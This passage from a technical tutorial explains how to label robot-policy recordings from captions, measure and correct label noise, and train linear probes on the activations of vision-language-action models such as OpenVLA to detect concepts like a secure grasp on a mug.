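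A language model can handle synonyms and negation better. LACY contains a related component, which judges whether two descriptions of an action agree. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model to answer 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement. They don't ask it to write out a confidence value, because such numbers can be unreliable. Instead they take the model's internal scores for the two answers, z₁ and z₀, and compute

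c = σ(z₁ − z₀).

For example, if z₁ is 2.0 and z₀ is 0.5, then c = σ(1.5), or about 0.82. When the system generates new training data, it keeps an action only if most of several descriptions of that action agree with the original instruction.

Agreement is too weak a criterion for labelling a concept, however. "The gripper closes on the mug" agrees with "the mug is held securely" because both could be true, but it doesn't imply it. A tester should ask the judge separately whether the caption implies the concept and whether it implies the opposite. If both answers are "no", the label is "not stated". Language-model judges typically err by inferring too much. A judge may infer that a robot that lifted a mug must have held it securely, which is plausible but is what the push test is supposed to establish.

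A probe can be trained without true-or-false labels by regressing onto sentence embeddings. An embedding model turns each caption into a vector, and the probe learns to predict that vector from the policy's activation. CALVIN includes these vectors, each 384 numbers long. To test a concept, the engineer checks whether the predicted vector is closer to the embedding of "the mug is held securely" or of "the mug is not held securely".

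Training a probe to predict a caption's embedding keeps more of the caption's content than a label does, but embeddings often place a sentence and its negation close together because the two share a topic and nearly all their words. If every caption in a recording is about a robot and a mug, a probe can come close to the right vector by predicting only that topic. A fair baseline therefore always predicts the average caption vector. With OpenVLA's activations of 4,096 numbers, the regression also has to fit about 1.6 million weights, compared with 4,097 for a yes-or-no probe. For a single concept such as a secure hold, three-valued labels seem the better choice.

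### Assigning the label to frames

Suppose the caption "the robot grasps the mug firmly and lifts it" covers frames 40 to 90 of a 100-frame attempt. The caption describes several events in sequence but doesn't give the frame at which each begins. Labelling all 51 frames "held securely" would mislabel those in which the gripper is still open.

The robot's log can supply the missing times. In this invented attempt, the fingers start closing at frame 44 and stop at frame 52, and the hand starts rising at frame 60. The log records no other finger movement. "Holding" here means the mug is in the hand and moves with it.

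| Concept | True | False | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing | 44–52 | 1–43 and 53–100 | None |
| Holding | 60–90 | 1–43 | 44–59 and 91–100 |
| Held securely | 60–90, provisionally | 1–43 | 44–59 and 91–100 |

The labels for "closing" come entirely from the log. For "holding", the log shows that the gripper was open up to frame 43, so those frames are labelled negative. From frame 60, the rising hand and the words "lifts it" together justify a positive label. The fingers may have gripped the mug at any point between frames 44 and 59, so the tester should leave these frames out. The last ten frames also stay unlabelled, because the caption ends at frame 90 and the mug could have slipped afterwards.

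"Held securely" uses the same frames as "holding", but its positive labels depend on the word "firmly" in the caption. If the caption were "the robot grasps the mug and lifts it", frames 60 to 90 would still count as holding but would have no label for security. The positive labels are also provisional until the tester checks a sample of them against push tests. The negative labels are reliable, but they are too easy to distinguish from the positives because they all come from frames with an open gripper. A useful set of labels also needs captions of loose or slipping holds.

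Two precautions reduce timing errors. Lu and colleagues paired each activation with the simulator's state at the same time step, so no label described a later moment. When Dalal and colleagues compared their models' answers with the movements, they kept a frame only if its direction label matched the labels of the next five frames, which removed brief changes of direction. A tester could apply a similar rule to captions and drop a few frames on each side of every transition. But for a grasp, a wide margin may remove the slips that matter most for training the probe.

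### Agreement between annotators and an audit

Before training a probe, the tester should check whether different people would assign the same labels. Suppose two annotators, Anna and Ben, each watch the same 100 lifts and judge whether the hold is secure. They agree on 80 lifts, answering "yes" for 70 and "no" for 10. Of the other 20, only Anna answers "yes" for 12 and only Ben does for 8.

That figure is misleading for the same reason that accuracy is misleading for a probe. Anna answers "yes" 82 times and Ben 78 times, so they would often agree even if neither looked at the video. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

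κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here pₑ = 0.82 × 0.78 + 0.18 × 0.22, or about 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, so Anna and Ben agree much less well than 80% suggests. They should discuss the 20 disputed lifts, write clearer rules and try again on new ones.

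The same calculation works with three values, so a tester can also use it to compare a language-model judge with a person who converts the same captions. But high agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct. Anna and Ben could agree that a wet mug is held firmly and both be wrong. Two runs of the same vision-language model might agree even more closely than Anna and Ben do, because they share biases.

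Only reference labels can expose such errors. In a hypothetical audit, a tester runs the push test on 100 simulated lifts, at one randomly chosen captioned frame in each. Testing several frames from one lift would add little, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Captions imply a secure hold in 60 of the lifts, and 51 of those pass the test, so the positive labels are right 85% of the time. Captions imply an insecure hold in the other 40, but 10 of those pass, so the negative labels are right 75% of the time. With only 60 positive cases, the true figure for the positive labels could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 92%.

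The tester should also run the push test on some frames whose captions don't mention the quality of the grip. If annotators write "firmly" only when a grip looks unusually strong, the labelled frames will over-represent obvious cases, and a probe may score better on them than on ordinary lifts.

The usefulness of the captions also depends on which mugs the errors come from. If all nine of the wrong positive labels come from wet mugs, the captions are reasonable labels for dry mugs but nearly useless for wet ones. A probe trained on them could then reproduce the annotators' judgement perfectly and still miss the holds most likely to fail.

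## Working with noisy and sparse labels

In the invented audit, 15% of the positive labels and 25% of the negative labels taken from captions were wrong. The harm these errors do depends on where they fall as well as how many there are. If they fall at random across the recording, a probe can still learn the right concept from enough examples. If they correlate with something else, such as the gripper closing, the probe will probably learn a different concept, however many examples it gets.

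Real datasets have many such errors. *ProcVLM* (2026) manually checked machine-generated subtask labels for 92,465 robot episodes. An episode passed only if every description was correct and every boundary fell within one second of the right moment. Overall, 49.4% of episodes passed, but only 33.4% of those in DROID did. Because a single mistake failed an episode, the share of wrong labels is probably much lower than the share of failed episodes.

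### Four kinds of defect

Label errors are random if they are independent of the policy's activations, given whether the grasp is actually secure. For example, an annotator who occasionally presses the wrong key makes random errors.

Other errors correlate with a confound. For example, annotators may write "grasps the mug" whenever the gripper closes, even if the mug isn't between the fingers. Captioning models may be especially prone to this. *InstructVLA* (2025) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on three images from each of 100 robot examples, without the human-written instruction. It did much worse than with the instruction, and in 32.5% of the common errors it had ignored the visual context. A model that ignores the images presumably describes what robots usually do, which is grasp the object successfully.

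A label can also be correct but shifted in time. A sample annotation in the prompts of *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) assigns "Grasp the white mug" to seconds 0 to 3, a segment that includes lowering the gripper, positioning it around the mug and closing it. A tester who relabels this segment as "holding" will mark frames with an open gripper as positive. The *ProcVLM* prompt makes such shifts more likely because it allows the captioning model to start a segment slightly early and end it slightly late.

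Finally, a tester can mislabel examples by recording "not held securely" whenever a caption doesn't mention the grip, because a caption may leave out a secure grip. If the robot tries several times, the *ProcVLM* prompt requires the model to mark only the final success, so the earlier failed grasps, which are the examples a probe for secure holds needs most, get no label of their own.

### How random errors lower the score

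Suppose a share a of the positive labels and a share b of the negative labels are wrong, and the errors are random in the sense above. Let A be the probe's true AUROC. When one compares a random frame labelled "secure" with a random frame labelled "insecure", there are four possibilities:

| Which labels are wrong | How often | Chance that the "secure" frame scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
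| Only "secure" | a(1 − b) | 1/2, since both holds are insecure |
| Only "insecure" | (1 − a)b | 1/2, since both holds are secure |
| Both | ab | 1 − A, since the order is reversed |

Multiplying each chance by its frequency and adding up gives

measured AUROC = (1 − a − b) × A + (a + b)/2.

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves this relationship. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.95 has a measured AUROC of 0.815, and even a perfect probe reaches only 0.85. An engineer who expected a good probe to score above 0.9 might wrongly conclude that the policy doesn't represent the concept.

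The formula can also be used to estimate the true AUROC from the measured one, though not very precisely. With the audit's error rates of 0.15 and 0.25, a measured AUROC of 0.77 corresponds to a true value of 0.95. But the audit is so small that the true value of a could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.08 and 0.26, and the corrected AUROC rises from 0.90 at the low end to an impossible 1.05 at the high end. A tester should therefore report the corrected score as a range, next to the uncorrected score.

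A common mistake is to put the annotator's error rates into the formula in place of a and b. These are the shares of "secure" and "insecure" labels that are wrong, so they depend on how common secure holds are. For example, an annotator might miss 10% of the secure holds and label 20% of the insecure ones secure. If 75% of the frames show a secure hold, a is about 0.07 and b about 0.27, and a perfect probe scores 0.83. If only 10% do, a is about 0.67 and b about 0.01, and the same probe scores 0.66. Values of a and b from one recording therefore can't simply be reused for another with a different share of insecure holds.

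Collecting more test labels with the same error rates doesn't raise the ceiling of 0.85, but more training data does reduce the harm from random errors in the training labels. The annotator above labels 90% of secure holds and 20% of insecure ones "secure", so frames that are more likely to show a secure hold are still more likely to get that label. The wrong labels don't pull the probe in a consistent direction, and over many frames the correct ones outweigh them. Menon and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible classifier can learn the right ranking even when the error rates, a and b, are unknown. However, their bound on how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one is multiplied by 1/(1 − a − b), which is about 1.4 for this annotator (a = 0.1, b = 0.2) and 10 when a and b add up to 0.9.

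When labels are few, a probe can fit their errors. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, trained linear probes on frozen image networks to sort pictures into ten categories. With correct labels, the probe on one network reached 88.8% accuracy. When they made 40% of about 4,000 training labels wrong at random, accuracy fell to 50.2%. Probes usually include a penalty on large weights, and setting its strength using 1,000 correctly labelled images brought accuracy back up to 85.9%. The experiments used synthetic errors and ordinary photographs, so the size of the recovery may not carry over to robot policies, but a VLA model's activations have even more dimensions in which a probe can fit errors.

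Random errors do more damage if a program carries a label forward in time. If it marks a mug as held from the frame labelled "grasp" until the frame labelled "release", one false "release" makes every later frame wrong, up to the next event. *RM-VLM* (2026) measured this effect in a simulated grid world, where a program tracks the state of a task from a stream of yes-or-no labels. On one set of tasks, flipping 0.5%, 2% and 5% of the labels at random corrupted the tracked state in 15%, 46% and 75% of episodes. A tracker that maintained probabilities over the possible states was less affected by the errors, and its advantage grew with the error rate.

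### When the errors follow the gripper

The AUROC formula fails when the label errors depend on something the probe can decode. For example, in a hypothetical set of 100 frames, the gripper holds the mug securely in 60, has closed without a secure hold in 20, and is open in 20. The captions for all 80 closed-gripper frames contain "grasps the mug", which the tester counts as a positive label.

| Probe | AUROC against the captions | True AUROC |
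|---|---|---|
| Detects only whether the gripper has closed | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Detects secure holds perfectly | 0.875 | 1.00 |

A tester who picked the probe with the higher measured score would pick the gripper detector. The formula predicts a measured score of 0.69 for that probe, but the actual measured score is 1.00 because the probe and the captions have the same errors. Collecting ten times as many captions of this kind would leave every number in the table unchanged, apart from sampling noise, and would make the tester more confident in the wrong probe.

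According to *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016), the ranking survives label errors that depend on the frame, as long as the frames most likely to be positive are still the most likely to get a positive label. A broad range of errors meets this condition, but those in the captions above do not, because the captions treat a gripper closed on air, which is never a secure grasp, the same as a firm hold.

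More data also doesn't correct a constant time shift in the labels. In the earlier 100-frame attempt, the gripper was closing from frame 44 to frame 52. If the label comes six frames late, which is one second at OpenVLA's speed, it covers frames 50 to 58, and six of its nine positive frames are wrong. A perfect probe for "closing" would get an AUROC of only about 0.63 against this label. A probe trained on many such labels would learn to detect the moments just after the gripper starts to close. The same shift matters much less for a hold that lasts 50 frames. If the shifts vary between annotations, more data helps average them out, but the learned transition becomes blurred.

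The source of a label partly indicates which errors to expect. *CycleVLA* (2026) prompts a language model to divide robot motion into subtasks, and cautions in the prompt that the label "stop" often appears while the robot is still moving. According to the same prompt, gripper labels are generally more reliable than motion labels, except for very brief ones. Correcting the timing with the gripper log doesn't help with captions that already follow the gripper too closely.

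### When captions don't mention the grip

If the tester leaves out all frames whose captions don't mention the grip, too few negative examples may remain. The tester can instead learn from positive and unlabelled data, in which some frames are labelled positive and the rest could be positive or negative.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, start from two assumptions. Annotators never mention a firm hold when there isn't one, and when there is one, they mention it with the same probability c, whatever else is true of the frame. The probability of a mention, given the activation h, is then

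P(mention | h) = c × P(secure | h).

The tester trains an ordinary probe to predict mentions and divides its output by c. If annotators mention that a hold is secure in 60% of the cases where it is, c is 0.6, and a predicted mention probability of 0.45 corresponds to a probability of 0.45/0.6 = 0.75 that the hold is secure. The usual cut-off of 0.5 for a secure hold becomes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for mentions. Someone who treated silence as a negative label and applied the 0.5 cut-off to the probe's output would have called this hold insecure.

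Dividing by a constant doesn't change the order of the scores, so the probe's true AUROC stays the same. The measured AUROC will still be too low if the tester counts frames with no mention as negatives. Suppose 60% of all frames show a secure hold and annotators mention it in 60% of those. Then 64% of all frames have no mention, and 37.5% of these show a secure hold. In the earlier formula, a is 0 and b is 0.375, so a perfect probe would have a measured AUROC of 0.81.

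Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging the probe's output over held-out frames that have a mention. In their illustration with two overlapping clouds of points, 20 such examples gave an estimate of 0.193, against a true value of 0.2. The method assumes that the inputs identify the positive cases with near certainty. This assumption is doubtful for grasps, because a policy without force sensors can't always distinguish a firm hold from a loose one. The average then falls below c, and dividing the probe's output by it overstates how secure the holds are.

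*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) points out that missing labels could mean that secure holds are rare or that annotators seldom mention them. Captions alone can't distinguish these cases, but a few reference labels can. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) notes that labelling a small random sample is enough to estimate how common the positive class is. If captions mention a firm hold in 36% of frames, and 60% of a random sample pass the push test, then the label frequency c is 0.36/0.60 = 0.6.

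The assumption that every secure hold is equally likely to be mentioned is the weakest part of the method. Suppose annotators mention 90% of the secure holds on the handle, where the fingers are easy to see, and 30% of those on the body of the mug. For a hold that is certainly secure, dividing the probe's output by an average c of 0.6 gives 1.5 on the handle and 0.5 on the body. A tester can see that 1.5 is wrong because a probability can't exceed 1, but 0.5 looks ordinary. The ranking is also wrong, since the probe now partly measures how visible the grip is. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) is about checking this assumption. For a single concept, a tester can do much of this check by comparing mention rates among audited secure holds on the handle and on the body.

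Captions also sometimes mention a firm hold when the hold is insecure. If this happens in a share f of the insecure cases, the conversion becomes (mention rate − f)/(c − f). With f = 0.1, a mention rate of 0.45 converts to 0.70 instead of 0.75.

### Why 4,000 frames can be worth only 79

Suppose annotators describe 40 of the 200 mug episodes. At 100 frames each, that gives 4,000 labelled frames, but neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene and usually have the same label. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in groups, called the design effect:

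design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of frames per episode and ρ is the correlation between two frames of the same episode. The effective sample size is the number of frames divided by the design effect. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 50.5, and the 4,000 frames carry about as much information as 79 independent ones.

If a probe gets 85% of these frames right, the margin of error is about 1 percentage point when all the frames are treated as independent, but about 8 points with 79 independent frames.

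More frames from the same episodes barely increase the effective sample size, which couldn't exceed 40/0.5 = 80 even with infinitely many frames per episode. Keeping only every tenth frame would still leave an effective size of about 73, if the correlation stayed the same. Describing the other 160 episodes would raise the effective size from 79 to about 396. An annotation budget therefore yields a larger effective sample when it is spread over many episodes, with few frames labelled in each. If an outcome label is the same throughout an episode, its ρ is 1, and 40 episodes give an effective sample size of 40.

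The formula is a rough guide for probes because it applies to averages and assumes that all pairs of frames in an episode are equally correlated. AUROC is not a simple average, and distant frames are usually less alike than adjacent ones. Resampling by episode avoids both problems. The tester draws 40 test episodes at random with replacement, keeps all the frames of each, and recomputes the AUROC. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give an interval for the score. If only a few of the episodes contain failures, the interval will usually be wide, which correctly reflects the limited evidence about failures.

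If frame 61 of an episode is in the training set and frame 62 is in the test set, the probe can score well by recognizing the episode. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) fitted linear probes to VLA models to predict the positions of the robot's wrist and the object. It avoided overlap between training and test episodes by assigning each whole episode to one of five parts of the data.

### An experiment with fewer labels

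Zheng, Cao and Liu (2026), in *Learning to Move from and for Manipulation Policies*, tested how many labels a probe on a frozen π0.5 needs. Their probes predict whether the policy will succeed from a given standing position, so that a mobile robot can choose where to stand before it starts a task. To get the labels, they ran the policy from candidate positions in simulation and counted successes. They trained logistic probes on 5%, 20%, 50% or all of the labels from one kitchen, then tested them on three kitchens with unfamiliar layouts. They repeated this with five different subsets of the labels.

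Each probe's score was its regret, the success rate at the best available position minus the success rate at the position the probe picked. For example, if the best position succeeds 80% of the time, a regret of 0.15 means the chosen position succeeds 65% of the time.

| Share of labels | Backbone (images and instruction combined) | Action expert (last layer) | Finished movement commands |
|---|---|---|---|
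| 5% | 0.211 | 0.174 | 0.275 |
| 20% | 0.177 | 0.148 | 0.258 |
| 50% | 0.176 | 0.151 | 0.216 |
| 100% | 0.176 | 0.158 | 0.214 |

For the action expert, going from 5% to 20% of the labels reduced the regret from 0.174 to 0.148. Using all of them gave 0.158, a slight rise that is within the variation between subsets. The choice of activations mattered at least as much as the number of labels. With 5% of the labels, the action expert did about as well as the backbone did with all of them, and clearly better than the movement commands.

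The plateau may have occurred because all the labels came from a single kitchen. More positions in a familiar kitchen may add little information about an unfamiliar one, just as more frames from one episode add little about the next. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this by adding training kitchens. Their probes also predict an outcome, task success, and their labels come from actual runs of the policy. The experiment is therefore encouraging about using few labels, but it doesn't show how many captions a probe for a language concept would need or how well it would tolerate wrong ones.

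### Which remedy to buy first

Loss correction changes how the probe learns from labels with known error rates. A loss is the penalty that training tries to minimize. Let L₁ be the loss if the hold is secure and L₀ the loss if it is insecure. Let r₁ be the share of secure holds that annotators label "insecure", and r₀ the share of insecure holds that they label "secure". For a frame labelled "secure", the corrected loss is

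[(1 − r₀)L₁ − r₁L₀] / (1 − r₀ − r₁),

and the formula for "insecure" swaps the two classes. With r₁ = 0.1 and r₀ = 0.2, this comes to about 1.14 L₁ − 0.14 L₀. Averaged over the random errors, it equals the loss that correct labels would give. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) credits this kind of correction to Natarajan and colleagues.

The correction is less useful for AUROC because random errors don't change the best ranking. It mainly helps when the tester needs accurate probabilities or a cut-off. It also requires estimates of the error rates r₀ and r₁, and a single pair of rates can't describe errors that vary with the state of the gripper.

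*Confident Learning* (2019) presents a method for finding wrong labels without knowing the error rates. The tester trains a probe and computes its probabilities for held-out episodes. Suppose the average probability of "secure" among frames labelled "secure" is 0.8. If the probe gives a frame labelled "insecure" a 0.9 probability of being "secure", the method counts that frame as a probable error because 0.9 exceeds the average. These counts estimate how often each true class receives each label. The tester can then remove the suspicious frames.

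The method finds a wrong label only when the probe disagrees with it. If the captions track whether the gripper is closed, the probe learns to do the same, and frames where the gripper has closed on air look correctly labelled. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes how noise in the predicted probabilities makes the method miss some less systematic errors too, so people need to check its output.

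Filtering out wrong labels seems especially difficult on frozen activations. In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) trained small networks on frozen features of medical images. The losses of correct and incorrect labels overlapped by 53% to 61%, although many methods assume that wrongly labelled examples have a higher loss. The best method depended on the kind of error. With 40% random errors on skin images, the ELR method reached 55.6% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the categories), compared with 51.9% for a filter based on the classifier's agreement with the labels. When the wrong labels instead came from similar-looking categories, the filter reached 56.7% and ELR 53.3%.

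Another method, Co-Teaching, kept an overall accuracy of 68% under those errors but recognized no cases from three of the rarer categories. In robot recordings, failed grasps are often the rare category, so a tester who filters labels automatically should check how many failures remain.

The audited test set is the remedy to start with. It contains frames with reference labels, from episodes kept out of training. The earlier audit of 100 simulated lifts would already work as one, since it has one frame per lift, with 61 secure and 39 insecure holds. It required 600 short push simulations, compared with 12,000 for labelling every tenth frame of the mug recording. If a probe's AUROC on these frames is 0.90, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.84 to 0.96, but it requires no assumption about how the caption errors arise.

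| Remedy | What it requires | What it helps with | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited test set | Push tests or other reference labels | Measuring the true score and all four kinds of defect | Conditions with too few audited frames |
| Tuning the weight penalty | A separate small set of reference labels | Random errors in the training labels | Errors that follow a confound |
| Loss correction | Error rates for each true class | Biased probabilities and cut-offs | Error rates that vary from frame to frame |
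| Confident learning | Predictions for held-out episodes | Choosing labels for a person to recheck | Errors that the probe has learned to repeat |

An audit also provides the error rates needed for loss correction and the mention rate c needed to handle silent captions. Comparing the errors for open and closed grippers, or for wet and dry mugs, can show whether the errors correlate with a confound. Tuning the weight penalty requires a second audited set, because tuning on the test frames would inflate the score.

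Cheap labels are worth having when the budget is small. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared mixtures of cheap and expensive labels for training language models. With a budget of $17, one method scored 69% when a cheap label cost one cent and 50% when it cost 50 cents. With a budget of $4,097, it scored 86% at either price. Captions for robot video cost less than a cent each, so a tester can usually afford to caption every episode once the audit shows that the captions are good enough to train on.

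## Recording activations and training a linear probe

Once a tester has labels, they run the frozen policy and save its activations with the label of the same frame. They then train a probe on some of the episodes and score it on the others. Training takes a few lines of standard code. Choosing which activations to save and how to split the episodes is harder, and these choices largely determine what a high score means.

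### Saving the activations

A hook is a small function attached to one layer that copies the layer's output each time the policy computes it. The tester stores each copy with its episode number, frame number and the label for that frame.

A layer may run several times per frame. OpenVLA, for example, generates the seven numbers of an action one at a time, with a separate pass through the network for each. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) kept the activation from the last pass. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) kept the one from the first pass, before the model had generated any part of the action. By the last pass, the input includes most of the action, so a probe could decode the movement from numbers the model has already generated. The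 first pass therefore seems better for probing a concept about the mug.

Models that compute many movements at once produce fewer activations than there are frames. If the policy in the mug example carried out 25 movements before computing new ones, each 100-frame attempt would give only four activations, and the whole recording would give 800 instead of 20,000. The tester can get the missing activations afterwards by running the saved images and joint readings through the policy without moving the robot. The tester can also run human demonstrations through the policy this way, but they don't contain the policy's own mistakes, which are needed to train a probe for secure holds.

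Storage also limits what the tester can keep. At two bytes per number, saving one position from all 33 sets of OpenVLA's activations takes about 270 kilobytes per frame, or 5.4 gigabytes for 20,000 frames. Saving all 256 image positions for the same frames would take about 1.4 terabytes, so selecting positions or averaging over them before saving is more practical.

### Choosing positions and layers

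In a model like OpenVLA, the last input position is a natural first place to record activations. Each position in the language model can draw only on itself and earlier ones, so only the last has access to the whole image and the whole instruction. The model also computes the first number of the action from this position. However, the activation there may keep little beyond what the model needs for that number.

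The alternative is to average the vectors at all positions. Buurmeijer and colleagues did this, as did Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*. An average covers the whole scene but dilutes small details. If the fingers and the mug's handle fill 8 of the 256 image patches, a change of 1 unit in those patches shifts the average over the image by only about 0.03. A change in lighting affects every patch, so averaging does not dilute it.

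*ProbeAct* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) aims to predict where objects are, so it averages the 16-by-16 grid of image positions down to a 4-by-4 grid, which preserves rough locations. This still leaves 65,536 numbers per frame, which it reduces to 1,024 with principal component analysis, a method that keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. *PAIR* (2026) reduces large activations to only 50 numbers. A reduction like this can discard a concept that changes the activations only slightly, so a low probe score afterwards doesn't show that the concept is missing from the original activations.

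The safest approach is to train a probe on every layer. Mahato and Ren trained probes to detect the steps just before a failure and got an AUROC of 0.952 at layer 8, 0.801 at layer 10 and 0.972 at layer 16. Probing only layer 10 would have underestimated what the model encodes.

Picking the best layer by its test score inflates the result. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.80 at all 33 depths and each measured score has a standard deviation of 0.03. If the errors were independent, the best of the 33 scores would average about 0.86. In practice, the inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar errors. It is easy to avoid if the tester picks the layer on a separate set of validation episodes and uses the test episodes only once, at the end.

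### Backbone or action expert

In a model with an action expert, the tester also has to choose which part to probe. Buurmeijer and colleagues probed only the backbone. Yang and Mokalla, in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, probed the action expert of π0.5 for movement direction and gripper state.

Probing the backbone is the better way to find what the policy has extracted from the images and the instruction. If a probe can decode a concept from the action expert, the concept has at least reached the part that computes the movement. But probing the action expert also makes it easier to mistake a planned movement for the concept. For example, a probe for "held securely" can score well by detecting that the policy is about to lift.

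Probing both the backbone and the action expert is more informative than probing only one. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) does this for a different concept: which of two places on the table matches the correct answer to a question. It trains a separate probe at every layer of both parts and compares the best above-chance score in each. A large drop from the backbone to the action expert suggests that information is lost on the way to the action.

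An action expert that refines random noise in several rounds produces a separate set of activations in each round, and the same study trains a separate probe for each set. Pooling the rounds would combine activations that are still mostly noise with others that describe a nearly finished movement.

### Splitting by episode

Splitting the data randomly by frame inflates a probe's score, because the probe can recognize episodes it was trained on. If the tester puts a random 20% of the mug recording's 20,000 frames in the test set, each of a test frame's two near-identical neighbours has an 80% chance of being in the training set, and there is a 96% chance that at least one of them is.

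The inflation can be extreme. Suppose we toss a coin for each of the 200 attempts and label all its frames "heads" or "tails". Nothing the robot does predicts this label, but a linear probe on OpenVLA has 4,096 weights, which is usually enough to fit any pattern of labels across 200 distinct attempts. If the frames within an attempt are similar enough, the probe could score close to 100% on the shuffled test frames. With whole attempts held out, it would score about 50%, which is chance level.

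For the mug recording, a reasonable split is 120 attempts for training, 40 for validation and 40 for testing. The tester should divide the 50 failures in the same proportion, which puts 30, 10 and 10 in the three sets. Ten failures are very few for a test set. *PAIR* makes fuller use of its data through cross-validation, which divides the episodes into five groups, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every group has served as the test set. With this method, all 50 failures in the mug recording would contribute to the score.

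Information can leak between the fitting and test data even when episodes are kept whole. Mahato and Ren ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks with a black rectangle covering part of the camera image, which lowered its success rate from 57% to 17%. Their AUROC of 0.972 comes from these runs. But the fitting and test runs started from the same stored scenes with the same random seed. They warn that the probe may partly recognize familiar scenes, so they claim only that the steps before a failure are separable in hindsight. When they replaced the rectangle with a shifted camera image, the AUROC fell to 0.689, even though the starting scenes still matched.

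A thorough test therefore has several levels. The easiest uses new attempts with the same mugs in a familiar layout, and the harder ones use mugs and layouts that are absent from the training set. Results at the harder levels vary widely. The probes of Dalal and colleagues fell from 86.0% to 21.4% accuracy when the tasks changed. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), by contrast, a linear probe on π0.5 trained on 50 episodes of adding a condiment still predicted how far the task had progressed in 100 episodes from outside the training conditions. Its average R² was 0.807. R² is the usual score for a probe that predicts a number:

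R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean).

An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the mean, and negative values are worse than that.

Before training, the tester should also drop labels that hardly vary, counting both frames and attempts. A label that is true in 2% of the mug frames would pass the 1% filter of Lu and colleagues, but those 400 frames might all come from four attempts. If the tester picks 40 test attempts at random, there is about a 41% chance that they include none of the four, and the tester then couldn't check whether the probe detects the concept.

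### Fitting the logistic probe

The probe computes p = σ(w · h + b), as before. Training looks for the weights w and the number b that minimize

loss = −(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²,

where the sum runs over the n training frames and y is 1 for a secure hold and 0 otherwise. The first part, called cross-entropy, penalizes confident mistakes most. If the hold is secure, a prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 costs 2.30.

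The second part, the regularization term, penalizes large weights. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights can often separate the training frames perfectly, whatever the labels are. The cross-entropy then keeps falling as the weights grow, so training increases them without limit. A larger λ makes the probe rely more on patterns that many frames share. The tester tries several values of λ and keeps the one with the best AUROC on the validation episodes. Some software uses an inverse penalty, C, instead, so a larger C means weaker regularization. *PAIR* uses C = 1. Molinari and colleagues used a different penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero.

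The penalty applies equally to all weights, so the activations should be on a common scale. The tester subtracts the mean of each of the 4,096 numbers and divides by its standard deviation. The tester must compute both statistics, and fit any principal component analysis, on the training episodes alone, because otherwise information about the test set leaks into the probe. Lu and colleagues skipped the rescaling and report that training still converged well.

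If secure frames outnumber insecure ones nine to one, the tester can multiply the loss on each insecure frame by nine to stop the probe from favouring the more common label. The probe's output then overstates the probability that a hold is insecure, so the tester needs to correct it before using it as a probability.

### When a nonlinear probe is justified

A linear probe can only form a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, which isn't enough to detect some concepts. Suppose the activation encodes the gripper's opening along one direction and the width of the mug's handle along another. The fingers can be holding the handle only if the two match. A larger opening means the fingers aren't both touching the handle, and a smaller one means they have closed beside it. No single cut-off on a weighted sum can separate the matches from both kinds of mismatch. A small neural network can,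 by computing something like the squared difference.

But then the probe may be making a comparison that the policy never makes. A high score would show that the activations contain enough information to compute the concept, which is a weaker finding than that a weighted sum of the activations can pick it out. In the extreme case, a large network trained on the activations before the first layer could learn to recognize secure holds from the image patches, as an ordinary vision system would.

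Whether the policy or the probe computes the information matters less if the tester only wants a monitor that works. Zhang and colleagues trained a nonlinear probe on 50,000 frames to predict object positions from the activations of OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA. They used its predictions to detect failed grasps and correct the robot's movements, which raised the success rate from 69.6% to 74.1% on a benchmark with altered scenes.

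When the goal is to learn what the policy represents, a nonlinear probe is justified mainly after a linear one has failed, and the tester should report both scores. So far, nonlinear probes seem to add little. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict how two mugs would move in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, and nonlinear probes raised R² by at most 0.03 over linear ones. Molinari and colleagues found no significant advantage for nonlinear probes in any of 48 comparisons, but they note that training on only 400 episodes may have put the larger probes at a disadvantage.

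### A probe for "grasped"

Lu and colleagues followed much of this procedure in the study closest to the mug example. They used a version of OpenVLA trained further on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of ten simulated tasks. In each task, the robot has to pick up whichever of two black bowls the instruction identifies by location and place it on a plate. The team ran each task until they had five successful episodes of it, for a total of 50.

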